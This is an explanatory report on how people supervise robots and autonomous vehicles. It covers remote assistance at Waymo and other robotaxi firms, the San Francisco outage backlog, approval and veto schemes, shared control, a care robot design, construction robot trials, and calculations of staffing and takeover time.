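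Waymo says it has no remote drivers, but in its reply to Markey it described a tool for moving a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained US team can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph for a short distance, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that only this team could move a stopped car, and that it had never done so outside training. Waymo doesn't count this as remote driving, but the label matters little for tracing responsibility because a person would still have decided that the car should move.

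Neither company seems to have announced a change to these limits by early December 2026. However, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets that November, according to *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026), so its tool has fewer roads to serve.

### Approving an act or a plan

Motional's robotaxis use approval for unusual situations. As Motional told Markey, when a car meets strange traffic controls at a pick-up point, it stops and sends a proposed plan to an agent, who can approve it or suggest another. The car then checks the road again and will not proceed if something is in the way, so it moves only if both the agent and the software allow it. May Mobility uses approval more sparingly. Its agents suggest or approve choices that might take a vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour, so they don't have to attend to ordinary turns.

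The decisions that need a person can change quickly. In 2022, about 90 percent of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, but by early 2026 the share was about 6 percent because the cars had become better at changing lanes. If people keep the same decisions that were sensible for them to make at launch, they may be approving things the robot now does well while nobody has considered its new difficulties.

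Engineers cannot approve each of a Mars rover's actions as it happens, so they approve a route beforehand. A signal takes about twenty minutes to arrive, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, so an engineer who saw a problem and sent a stop command would be about forty minutes too late. Engineers normally draw the route themselves, with waypoints no more than about 100 metres apart. R&D World attributes some of this caution to the loss of the Spirit rover, which became stuck in soft soil in 2009.

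On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres on routes that Anthropic's Claude models had planned. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* explains that the AI chose waypoints, the places where the rover takes up new instructions, from the same images and data that human planners use. The AI drew the route, which NASA describes as made "without the input of human route planners", but engineers still had the final decision. The news aggregator Particle.news, in *NASA Confirms Perseverance’s First AI-Planned Drives on Mars*, reports that they reviewed the plan, made minor edits and checked more than 500,000 variables in a simulation before sending it.

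In the four-stage model, the AI did most of the analysis and proposed an action, people chose it, and the rover carried it out. Matthias's imagined Mars vehicle also followed a route that no human had drawn, but nobody had approved that route. If Perseverance had hit a rock visible in the images, an inquiry could have started with the people who approved the plan. They could not have answered in the same way for soft ground that looked firm. They also did not approve every turn of the wheels, and NASA's map of the second drive shows the planned and actual paths as separate lines.

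### When silence counts as consent

A timed veto, level 6 on the Sheridan and Verplank scale, takes much less of the supervisor's time than approval because they only have to respond to bad proposals. Suppose a robot proposes 200 acts a day and 2 percent of them are wrong. Its supervisor misses 5 percent of the notices at random but catches every error in the ones they read. With a veto, the robot carries out an average of 0.2 wrong acts a day, or one every five days. Requiring approval would prevent all of these, but the missed notices would hold up an average of ten acts a day, nearly all of them harmless.

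Which decisions the person should keep depends on how much harm a wrong act does compared with a delay, and on whether anyone can reverse the act. A restaurant would probably prefer one tray at the wrong table every five days to ten late meals a day, but a hospital shouldn't accept the same error rate for injections.

The calculation also assumes that missed notices are independent, but a supervisor who has fallen asleep or lost the connection misses all of them. A veto period should therefore begin only when the system has evidence that a person has received the notice, and a broken link should cancel the act. Letting a proposal pass is a decision much like approval, but only if the person has read it. For weapons, the veto period may last only seconds, so it can be hard to tell whether a person who didn't object had read the proposal.

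### Answering the robot's questions

Waymo's ordinary assistants respond when a car sends a request, but they do not watch the cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes how an assistant provides information or advice, which the car then uses or rejects. The request may be about anything from whether the cabin is clean to how to get around an obstacle. The car keeps driving while it waits, and usually resolves the question before anyone answers.

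On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and stop arms out while it picked up children. The car sent an assistant in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by US transport safety investigators, records that five other vehicles also passed the bus and that nobody crashed.

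All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and Markey's office argues that this case casts doubt on the claim. The doubt is justified for some kinds of advice. When an assistant suggests a path, the car can check it against what its sensors detect, and Waymo has published a video of a car delaying a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. But when the car requests help identifying something, it does so because its software can't identify it confidently, so it has less to check the answer against. The car's ability to reject advice is therefore a weak safeguard against a wrong identification.

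Markey's office also wonders whether a slow connection gave the assistant outdated information. That seems unlikely to be the main cause, because the car and the bus were both stationary and the stop arms were still out when the car left. The design of the question may have mattered more. The assistant could give either answer with one click, even though a mistaken "yes" would only have made the car wait briefly and a mistaken "no" sent it past children. Waymo could require a second person to confirm a "no", or keep the car still until its own cameras detected that the arms had folded.

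This arrangement also depends on the robot detecting that it needs help. If a car classifies a closed lane as open with high confidence, nothing prompts it to request help, and because the assistants aren't watching, nobody else may notice the mistake.

### Limits set in advance

A person who sets a limit for a robot makes one decision that covers thousands of later ones. The limit can be a speed, an area or a type of road, such as lanes without cyclists. The person who set it should be able to explain why the robot was safe within it.

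Later review is useful only if someone acts on the results and tests whether the remedy worked. In May 2026 Waymo restricted its freeway service after incidents in construction zones, made corrections, and began restoring the service in late July. Its cars then entered another active construction closure, and one tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymo cars from freeways until the company could show that they detect and respond to such hazards safely, as Nusca reports. Waymo had identified the right problem in its first review but began restoring the service before solving it.

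### Shared control and the blended command

Each arrangement so far gives a particular decision to one party. In shared control, the person and the robot act on the same movement at the same time. A common method is to blend their commands:

u = (1 − α)·human + α·robot

Here u is the command that the motors receive, and α sets the robot's share of control, from 0 (the person has full control) to 1 (the robot has full control).

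Imagine a powered wheelchair approaching a pillar, with α at 0.4. The rider steers 20 degrees left and the software steers 20 degrees right. If we count left as negative, the chair receives

u = 0.6 × (−20) + 0.4 × 20 = −12 + 8 = −4

and turns only 4 degrees left. If it needs to turn at least 10 degrees to either side to miss the pillar, it will hit it, although the rider and the software had each chosen a safe direction.

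The rider can truthfully say that their own steering would have missed the pillar, and the software's maker can show the same for the robot's command. The weights do not divide the blame, because 60 and 40 percent are only shares of a steering angle. Nobody can work out the two commands from the movement alone either, because a rider steering straight ahead and software steering 10 degrees left would also have produced a 4-degree left turn. Even a record of the rider's input could mislead, since a rider who has learned that the chair resists might push to 30 degrees to get 10.

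The designer has the most to explain here, for averaging two commands when the only safe routes went around either side of an obstacle. Blending works better when the two commands roughly agree, as when the software smooths a rider's tremor. For obstacles, the designer could have the chair follow the rider's steering unchanged and stop if that steering would cause a collision. After a crash, investigators could then ask why the rider steered that way and why the software failed to stop the chair.

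### Variable autonomy

Sheridan and Verplank contrasted shared control with traded control, in which the person and the computer take turns. Traded control is one form of variable autonomy, which Reinmund and colleagues define as a strategy of changing a robot's level of autonomy during operation in response to its context. In their review of 42 papers, they identify the field's central problems as who starts a change, why and when.

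A distant operator might steer a rescue robot while the connection is good and let it work by itself when the connection fails. This arrangement may be the only way to reach survivors inside a collapsed building, but it gives the robot the most freedom when nobody can see what it is doing.

In homes, the difficulty is more often deciding whether the person or the robot leads. *Towards Natural Language Environment* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research finding that human leadership builds trust but adds mental work, while robot leadership is efficient but can leave people feeling they have lost control. Letting the lead change with the task combines some of the advantages but requires more communication about who is leading.

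A designer can reduce the confusion with a few rules for every shift:

1. *Starting it.* A person may take a decision away from the robot at any time when it is safe to do so. The robot may ask for help or enter a fallback state, but it may give itself more freedom only in circumstances that a person has approved beforehand.
2. *Conditions.* The system checks that the new arrangement can work before changing to it. Tesla, for example, requires a good connection and a healthy vehicle before it accepts remote commands.
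3. *Acceptance.* The robot keeps control until the person has accepted it, which has to allow for the time people need to understand the scene.
4. *No acceptance.* If nobody accepts in time, the robot enters its fallback state.
5. *Return.* Somebody has to declare the person's part finished. The conditions for returning control should be stricter than those for keeping it, or a flickering signal will pass it back and forth every few seconds.

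The person also needs to know why control has shifted. The Hollywood operator took over because of the intersection, but the decision that mattered was whether to cross the police tape.

### Where the robot goes when nobody answers

A robot has to be able to reach its fallback state without the help it failed to get. If a specialist does not answer, an Aurora truck is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. A Waymo car that loses its connection can keep driving until it finds a place to pull over. Motional's cars also stop when they lose their connection, and if nobody can solve the problem remotely, the company may send staff to the car.

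Markey's office objects that these plans assume a car can reach safety without advice. The objection is strongest when the car doesn't understand the road. A car that has misread a construction zone may stop where workers are about to walk. Designers should therefore test the fallback in the situations most likely to trigger it, not only by cutting the connection on a clear road.

Stopping is also safer in some places than in others. A pavement robot can usually wait where it is, but a car stopped in a freeway lane is a hazard, which is why Waymo built its 2 mph tool and Tesla permits remote driving. The designer needs to know how long the fallback state stays acceptable and who will arrive before then.

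### A robot that hands out medicine

Reinmund and colleagues describe an imaginary care robot that manages medicines for older people. Some users need only a spoken reminder, while someone with dementia may need the robot to move around the house and do more. A person could miss their medicine if the robot has too little autonomy, or lose their sense of independence if it has too much.

Suppose such a robot works in the home of a woman with early dementia. It carries a locked box with a separate compartment for each dose, and a community nursing service employs its supervisors. The decisions could fall as follows:

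| Decision | Who makes it | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Which medicines, how much and when | Her doctor | The robot warns the service a week before the prescription ends, and releases nothing after that date |
| Whether the box contains the right tablets | The pharmacist, with a barcode check by the robot | The compartment stays locked |
| When to remind her | The robot, within hours she has agreed | The robot needs no answer |
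| Whether the person at the box is the patient | The robot, or a nurse on video if it is unsure | The compartment stays locked |
| Whether to release a dose on time | The robot, within the doctor's limits | The robot needs no answer |
| Whether to release a late dose | A nurse, each time | The compartment stays locked and a second nurse gets the request |
| Whether to take the tablet | The patient | The robot reports an untaken dose |
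| What to do if she has fallen or seems ill | A nurse | The robot calls the emergency services |
| Whether the robot should do more for her | The doctor and the patient, with her family if she wishes | Nothing changes |

The robot releases an ordinary dose by itself because the doctor has already made the important decisions, and a nurse who had to approve every morning tablet would soon do it without looking. A late dose is different because the patient may already have taken a tablet from an old packet, which the robot can't detect, or the next dose may be close. A timed veto would be a bad choice here, because the robot could release a second dose if the nurse didn't respond.

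For example, her morning dose is due at eight, and the doctor allows her two hours to take it. The robot reminds her at eight and again at half past, but she does not come. At ten it locks the compartment and asks the nurse on duty whether to offer the dose late. If the nurse has not answered by a quarter past, it asks a second nurse. If neither has answered by half past, it tells the patient that the compartment is locked and that someone will contact her, and it alerts the service's duty manager, who must send a person.

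The robot's fallback is to keep the box locked, but this is safe only for a while. A car parked at the roadside can wait for hours, whereas a late dose of some medicines can become dangerous much sooner. For each medicine, the doctor should record whether the patient can skip a missed dose or needs help by a certain time, and the service should use that record to set the robot's deadlines. If the patient may have fallen, waiting is the more dangerous choice, so the robot calls for help when the nurses don't answer.

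Suppose she took a tablet from a kitchen drawer at seven and the robot released another at eight, so she received a double dose. The robot stayed within its limits, and no nurse was asked to decide anything. But those limits were safe only if all her tablets came from the box. The inquiry should ask who was supposed to clear the drawer when the robot arrived, and whether the service had given anyone that job.

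## Estimating how much of the benefit of full autonomy remains

The medicine robot can release most doses by itself, but the nursing service still has to pay a nurse to be available at ten o'clock in case one is late. Whether supervision preserves most of the benefit of full autonomy depends on how much such costs add up to. They affect some of the expected benefits far more than others:

- *Keeping people out of danger.* Supervision from a distance costs almost nothing here, unless someone has to go and fetch the robot when it fails.
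- *Saving labour.* This depends on how many robots one person can supervise.
- *Speed.* The robot loses time when it waits for an answer, or when a person does slowly what it could have done quickly.
- *Precision.* Supervision does little harm if the robot keeps the precise part of the work.
- *Working round the clock.* A robot can work all night only if its supervisor does too. Filling one post for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and sickness.

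### What a person added to a construction robot

*A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of running a two-armed robot meant for work on the outside of tall buildings. The robot had to drill into a concrete plate, place a bracket and fasten screws. In teleoperation, an operator in a virtual-reality headset moved both arms. In the semi-autonomous mode, the operator picked the target and brought the tool or bracket close to it, while the robot did the fine alignment and ran the drill or screwdriver. In the automatic mode, the robot followed a programmed sequence with no human help after the start.

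Ten operators who had never used virtual-reality teleoperation practised briefly, then made ten attempts at each task in each of their two modes. The robot also made 100 automatic attempts at each task. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and how long the successful ones took on average.

| Task | Teleoperation | Semi-autonomous | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drilling | 53%, 92.5 s | 82%, 38.7 s | 96%, 15.0 s |
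| Placing a bracket | 4%, 198.6 s | 81%, 74.3 s | 97%, 41.2 s |
| Fastening a screw | 3%, 231.4 s | 68%, 109.6 s | 93%, 58.4 s |

The automatic mode performed best on all three tasks. The conditions suited it, because Chen and colleagues ran these tests in a laboratory with calibrated cameras and targets chosen beforehand. They also counted a drilling attempt as successful if it left any measurable hole without a jam, a safety stop or a timeout. Even the holes drilled in automatic mode were on average 15 mm from the mark, so an installer might reject some of them.

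These results give a rough estimate of how much benefit remained. Going from teleoperation to automatic drilling raised the success rate by 43 percentage points, and the semi-autonomous mode achieved 29 of those, or about two thirds. The share was 83 percent for brackets and 72 percent for screws. For time saved, it was between 69 and 79 percent on all three tasks. But the teleoperation baseline came from novices, who had to turn the arm around to reach parts behind the concrete plate, which made the bracket and screw tasks especially hard. If trained operators could drill successfully 70 percent of the time by teleoperation, the semi-autonomous mode, with its 82 percent success rate, would achieve less than half of the possible gain.

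In a separate drilling test, Chen and colleagues gave the operator control of one more step at a time. Success fell only from 96 to 92 percent when the operator chose the target, and to 88 percent when the operator also brought the drill close. It fell much further, to 72 percent, when the operator took over the fine alignment, and the average tilt of the hole rose from 3 to 12 degrees. When the operator also controlled the drilling, success was 58 percent.

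### When conditions got worse

The automatic mode could not adapt to changes in its surroundings, so Chen and colleagues repeated the drilling under eight kinds of disturbance, with 100 new attempts per mode under each.

| Condition | Semi-autonomous success | Automatic success |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 82% | 96% |
| Objects falling past | 82% | 93% |
| A quarter of the view blocked | 81% | 91% |
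| Dim light | 80% | 75% |
| Changing coloured light | 76% | 63% |
| Half of the view blocked | 77% | 56% |
| Robot's own arm in the way | 75% | 47% |
| Other moving objects | 74% | 42% |
| Three quarters of the view blocked | 73% | 33% |

Involving a person was worthwhile in six of the eight disturbed conditions. For a site manager who had to choose one mode for a whole job, the break-even point would depend on the mix of holes. If every hole were either in normal conditions or three-quarters hidden, the semi-autonomous mode would produce more successful holes than the fully autonomous mode once about 26 percent were three-quarters hidden.

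It would be better to run the robot automatically and call a person only for the hidden holes. If that worked perfectly, success would be 96 percent on the clear holes and 73 percent on the hidden ones, and the operator would be free most of the time. The robot already rejects a target when its image-recognition software is not confident enough, so low confidence could also prompt a call for help. Chen and colleagues didn't test this, and it would miss cases in which the software was confident but wrong.

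Some of the operator's advantage may have come from being able to retry a failed step, which the automatic mode could not do. Letting the automatic mode retry might close part of the gap, though it would probably fail again if the target stayed hidden.

The operators also found semi-autonomous drilling much easier. Their workload averaged 32.9 out of 100 on a standard questionnaire, compared with 61.7 for teleoperation. However, each robot still needed one operator. The experiment is therefore good evidence that supervision can preserve precision and some of the speed, but it provides much less evidence about labour.

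### Surgery, homes and deliveries

Surgeons directly control most hospital surgical robots from a console. Leaving fine alignment to the robot might improve precision, but probably by less than in the drilling, because surgeons train for years and Chen's operators had twenty minutes to get used to the headset. It would save the surgeon little time unless the surgeon could safely leave one patient to help another. For patients, the small time saving hardly weakens the case for a supervised robot, since they care more about the result of the operation than the number of staff.

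Remote workers can help home humanoids, which are robots with roughly human bodies, with chores the robots have not mastered. If a worker steers the robot through an entire ten-minute chore, the household is spared the chore, but the worker spends at least ten minutes on it, so no labour is saved overall. This may still be valuable to a disabled person who wants fewer visitors. A humanoid that asked which cupboard the plates belonged in, and then put them away by itself, would need only a few seconds of a person's time.

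*Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019) tested this briefer kind of help with robots that move objects by pushing them. One person guided four robots in parallel. Running twenty scenes one after another, with a limit of 300 seconds each, can take up to 100 minutes of the person's time, but running them in groups of four takes at most 25. The robots took slightly longer to plan their movements and succeeded less often when they shared a person, and the system waited an average of 15 seconds for human input.

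Pavement delivery has gone further. The Seoul robots described earlier need help over only 0.8 percent of their distance, but staffing depends on the share of time they need help, which the company has not published. Suppose they average 5 km/h alone and 1 km/h while a person is helping. They would then need help about 4 percent of the time, or one minute in 26. At that rate, the service's ratio of one operator to about 20 robots would be plausible only if robots rarely needed help at the same time.

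### How many robots one person can handle

The number of robots that one person can handle at once is called fan-out. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper on military robot swarms, gives a formula equivalent to

robots per person = NT / IT + 1

NT, the neglect time, is how long a robot can work alone before its performance becomes unacceptable. IT, the interaction time, is how long it needs a person's help. The extra 1 is for the robot the person is helping while the others work.

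If a robot works alone for 20 minutes and then needs a person for one minute, one person can support at most 20/1 + 1 = 21 robots. With 21 robots, the person would be busy every minute of the shift, and the robots would have to need help exactly in turn. If two needed help at once, one would have to wait.

One way to allow for this is to add the waiting time to IT. If each robot waits one minute for attention, the answer falls to 20/2 + 1 = 11. With 11 robots on a 22-minute cycle, the person spends half of the time helping robots, and the other half leaves room to deal with requests that arrive together. One minute is a short wait, though. With four minutes of waiting, the same formula gives only 5 robots.

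Early experiments seemed to find a limit on how many robots one person could control. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes a study in which users assigned search goals to simulated robots, and the gains levelled off at about 8 robots. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* cites work in which one operator commanded 8 to 12. Those numbers depended heavily on the task, and the Seoul service already exceeds them. A person who gives one command to a whole group can manage far more robots than one who must attend to each robot separately.

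Supervision also includes noticing when a vehicle needs help but hasn't asked for it. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) separates the fleet manager, who looks for problems across many vehicles, from the remote operator, who helps one vehicle at a time. It cites an argument that one person can't do both jobs at once because understanding a single scene takes too much attention. A company that wants someone to notice unreported problems therefore needs additional staff, however high its fan-out.

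A person may be able to handle more than one request at a time, though. In *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote operators helping automated vehicles past road works, operators were more satisfied with two parallel requests than with one. The operators were alert and rested, so the result is weak evidence about people seven hours into a night shift.

### A queue on Waymo's figures

In February 2026 Waymo said that about 70 remote assistants were on duty around the world at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant. The 70 included a team that deals with collisions and emergency services, so fewer were available for ordinary questions.

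Waymo has not disclosed how often its cars request help, so this estimate of the queue rests on assumptions. If all 3,000 cars are in service, each makes one 60-second request an hour, and all 70 assistants are available, the requests create 3,000 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep 50 assistants busy on average. If the requests also arrive independently, only about one in 200 will have to wait, according to a standard call-centre formula.

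If each car makes three requests an hour, the work rises to 9,000 minutes an hour, which would need 150 assistants. The 70 assistants can answer only 4,200 requests an hour, so the backlog grows by 4,800 an hour. The system reaches its limit at 1.4 requests per car per hour, only 40 percent above the comfortable rate of one.

The backlog could keep growing this way only if cars kept driving and making new requests while they waited. If each car stops until somebody answers, it can have only one request outstanding, and the queue eventually levels off. Seventy assistants answering 4,200 requests an hour can keep 1,400 cars moving if each car makes three requests an hour. Even with every assistant constantly busy, the other 1,600 cars, more than half the fleet, would be standing still at any given moment. Each request would wait about 22 minutes for an assistant.

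Waymo's design is somewhere in between. Its cars usually keep driving while they wait for an answer, so a delay is harmless in ordinary traffic. Delays become dangerous when something makes many cars stop and wait for the same kind of answer.

The fleet has grown since February, to around 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026). At one request per car per hour, a fleet of that size would keep between 67 and 75 assistants busy. Waymo must have hired more people, reduced the number of requests or accepted a smaller staffing margin, unless its cars were sending requests much less often to begin with. It doesn't seem to have published a newer staffing figure by early December 2026.

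### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also acknowledges that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and that slow answers added to the congestion.

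*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars in the affected area had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes. In 96 percent of these, the car eventually drove on without anyone coming to move it. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, counted at least 63 cases where someone had to retrieve the car.

Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, including one that lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. One stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and a third held up a public transport vehicle for 41 minutes. SFMTA cautioned that its staff had been recording emergencies rather than measuring robotaxis, and that the power cut would have caused delays anyway. Waymo treated the length and location of each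 stoppage as confidential, so the city could not work out how much worse the cars had made the delays.

Waymo's assistants may have had just enough capacity for the average number of requests. Suppose that Waymo had its February fleet and staff that day, and that each of the 7,000 crossings needed a one-minute check. Firefighters responded to the substation fire at 2:18 p.m., and Waymo suspended service at 5:55 p.m. If all the checks fell within that period, they would have kept about 32 assistants busy on average. The rest of the fleet, at one request an hour, would have occupied another 36. The total is 68, just under the 70 on duty, so any bunching of requests would have produced a queue. Many crossings probably needed no check, but some checks must have taken longer than a minute, and assistants also had to deal with collisions, passengers and emergency crews.

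Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product for driving behaviour, gave a similar account at a city hearing in March 2026. According to The Voice of San Francisco, he said the cars managed well at first but made more and more requests as the outage went on into the evening, and some stood at intersections while they waited. Suspending the service did not immediately clear the streets. SFMTA received the most reports between six and eight in the evening, after the suspension.

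Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noted that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so somebody might have to free particular cars before the rest could move. This is difficult when assistants treat every car as a separate case. It also makes fan-out calculations less reliable, because a correct answer for one car doesn't get it moving if the car in front is still waiting.

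Waymo's main remedy was to give its cars information about regional outages so they could cross dark intersections more decisively. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, a member of the city's legislature, wanted the company to expand its staff and be able to call on many more people in an emergency. Reducing the cars' requests for confirmation works faster than hiring, but it also removes a human check. If Waymo had good evidence that the cars were safe at dark signals, the confirmations had been delaying them for little benefit, but otherwise the company was accepting more risk to solve a staffing problem.

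Other events can cause the same problem. Wong, in *China’s robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*, describes a hailstorm in Beijing in September 2025 that sent many of Pony.ai's cars to the roadside at once. A remote assistant spent several hours checking that the cars had stopped safely and calling the passengers inside. The queue was tiring for the staff and presumably for the passengers. The important difference from San Francisco is that the cars had reached a safe place out of traffic by themselves.

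### What supervision costs in labour

Waymo's February figures allow a better estimate of the labour cost than of the queue, because the labour cost can be calculated without knowing the number of requests. Keeping seventy assistants on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo's cars gave about 400,000 rides a week, so each ride took less than two minutes of an assistant's time, including time spent waiting for requests. At an assumed cost of $30 an hour, that is about 90 cents a ride.

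The cars covered about four million miles a week, or 10 miles per ride. A human driver would need half an hour for that distance, again assuming an average speed of 20 mph. By this measure, remote assistance takes about 6 percent as much staff time as driving, so 94 percent of the saving in driving labour remains. Even with more cautious staffing of 150 assistants on duty at all times, enough on average for the imagined rate of three requests an hour, each ride would take less than four minutes of an assistant's time and 87 percent of the saving would remain.

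Other estimates give much lower ratios of cars to people. Wong cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of 6 vehicles per remote worker now, rising to 26 by 2035. China's regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles, according to Human Progress, but have since relaxed the rule. Some of the difference from Waymo's 43 may arise because Waymo's figure counts only the people on duty at one time. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes about 294 employees working 40-hour weeks, so a fleet of 3,000 cars has only about 10 cars per employee. Advertising the number of cars per person on duty therefore makes a company's labour costs look about a quarter of what they are.

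Remote assistants are also a minority of the people who keep a robotaxi running. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) summarises George Washington University research based partly on interviews with 27 industry and regulatory experts. In the researchers' models, replacing ordinary taxis with robotaxis cut frontline jobs by 57 to 76 percent, but labour remained a significant expense. Leah Kaplan, one of the researchers, warns in George Washington University's *Rethinking the Road* that this behind-the-scenes human labour is easy to forget.

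That range compares robotaxis with ordinary taxis, but the benefit claim compares supervised robots with fully autonomous ones. Many of the remaining jobs would exist in either case. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, similarly said in an article by Burleigh (2026), *Waymo co-CEO insists its robotaxis aren’t eliminating human jobs*, that people will still have to change the tyres and calibrate the sensors. Full autonomy would remove the need for remote assistants but not for mechanics, so the study's figures overstate how much of the benefit is lost by keeping supervision.

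Recent accounts from China suggest that a supervised service can cover its running costs. *财报横评丨Robotaxi盈利拐点初现？* (刘, 2026), a comparison of Chinese robotaxi companies' results, reports that Pony.ai's finance chief said in November 2026 that its cars in Guangzhou and Shenzhen were each making a profit. The calculation included pay for remote assistants and ground staff, so the cost of supervision evidently did not prevent a profit. Depreciation of the car made up about half the cost, and those wages, charging, cleaning and repairs, insurance, parking and communications made up the rest. Pony.ai as a whole was still losing money, and it spent more on research and development than it earned in revenue.

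Salvador reports that a robotaxi's competitiveness depends most on how far it drives in a year and how much of its time it spends on paid work. Supervision affects both. A car that waits twenty minutes for an assistant costs very little in wages, but it earns nothing during that time and may hold up the traffic behind it.

### Where the claim holds

There is good evidence that supervision preserves most of the benefit of full autonomy for robotaxis in ordinary traffic. It also seems to do so for pavement deliveries and similar work in which a robot can wait safely and a person can answer in about a minute. In construction, supervision makes a robot slower when everything is in its expected place but more reliable when its view is blocked, which is likely to happen often on a real building site. In surgery, supervision could preserve most of the possible gain in precision but would save little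 labour.

If the aim is to save labour, the claim fails for a home humanoid that a worker steers the whole time. It also fails when the robot can't wait for a person's instructions, for example when an enemy has jammed a drone's radio link.

Some robots fall in between, needing little help on most days and a great deal on a few. The organisation operating them should plan its staffing around the worst hour. Suppose the nursing service has 300 medicine robots, all with a ten o'clock deadline, and on a normal morning five patients are late. At three minutes each, one nurse can handle them in 15 minutes. Then a network fault stops all 300 robots from giving their reminders, and every patient misses the dose. Two nurses would need seven and a half hours to handle the requests. Hiring more nurses for a morning that may come once a year would be expensive. The service could instead spread the deadlines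 over the morning where the doctors allow it, have the robots store their reminder times so that they don't depend on the network, and have the nurses start with the patients whose medicine cannot wait.

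## Making sure the supervisor can act in time

Even when an organisation employs enough supervisors to answer every request, they can notice a danger too late or misjudge it. One reason is the kind of work that automation leaves them. Writing about people who run industrial processes, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. She called this remainder "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and added that designers may have given little thought to supporting it (quoted in Inner Airmanship, *Isn't it ironic, don't you think*, 2018).

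The operator's physical skills also fade without use, so a former expert may perform like a beginner after a long period of only watching. Experienced operators can move a process smoothly to a new output level with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators make the output swing back and forth around the target. Operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong, which requires unusual actions and more skill than normal running.

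Bainbridge's argument about physical skill applies most directly to teleoperation. A remote assistant who only answers questions has no steering skill to lose, but the questions probably get harder as the robot improves. Motional's cars, for example, now rarely need help with the stationary obstacles that once prompted most of their requests.

### Attention, awareness and automation bias

People pay less attention to a machine that nearly always works. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while a computer watched the engine gauges and corrected faults. The volunteers were supposed to catch the faults the computer missed. They caught about a third of them when the computer's reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when it kept switching between high and low. Volunteers who only had to watch the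 gauges caught nearly all of them, so the other duties explain much of the problem.

A supervisor who looks up in time may still not understand the scene. In 2017 Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter showed 34 people animated clips, 1 to 20 seconds long, of traffic on a three-lane road. After each clip, the viewers placed the cars on a plan of the road and estimated their speeds. Their placement of the cars improved with clip length up to about 7 to 12 seconds, and their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds.

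Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task with gauges that were always correct. Half the students also had a computer that alerted them to events they needed to respond to, but it missed a few. Students with the computer responded to 59 percent of the missed events, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the computer recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about two thirds of the time. Automation bias may also have contributed to US Patriot missile crews shooting down allied aircraft in 2003.

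An alarm can get a supervisor to look back at the screen, but they still won't have seen what happened in the seconds they missed. It also does little for a supervisor who is already looking at the right gauge but believes the computer instead.

### A time budget

To prevent harm, a supervisor has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and send a command, and the robot then has to act on it. If the supervisor is remote, images from the robot also take time to reach them. A designer can add up these times and compare the total with the time available before harm occurs.

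In 2019 Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies of people taking over from automated cars. The average takeover took about 2.7 seconds, but the averages for particular groups and situations ranged from 0.7 seconds to nearly 20. People were slower when they were holding a device, and faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Volunteers in an experiment probably expect something to happen, so a supervisor late in an uneventful shift may well be slower.

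Transmission takes much less time. Waymo's reply to Senator Edward J. Markey gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. Markey's office also obtained figures from other companies. Nuro's delay was 200 milliseconds, while Motional's was 300 from the car to the assistant and 80 in the other direction. May Mobility's was usually 100 to 140, with a worst case of 500. The US has no federal standard for these delays.

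Suppose a remote supervisor is watching a car travelling at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) and can order it to brake. The table uses Waymo's US delay and the average takeover time of 2.7 seconds. The split of those 2.7 seconds between noticing, understanding and deciding is an assumption.

| Step | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| The picture reaches the supervisor | 0.15 s | 2.0 m |
| The supervisor notices the danger | 0.7 s | 9.4 m |
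| The supervisor understands it | 1.2 s | 16.1 m |
| The supervisor decides and presses the button | 0.8 s | 10.7 m |
| The command reaches the car | 0.15 s | 2.0 m |
| The car brakes hard to a stop | 1.9 s | 12.8 m |
| Total | 4.9 s | 53 m |

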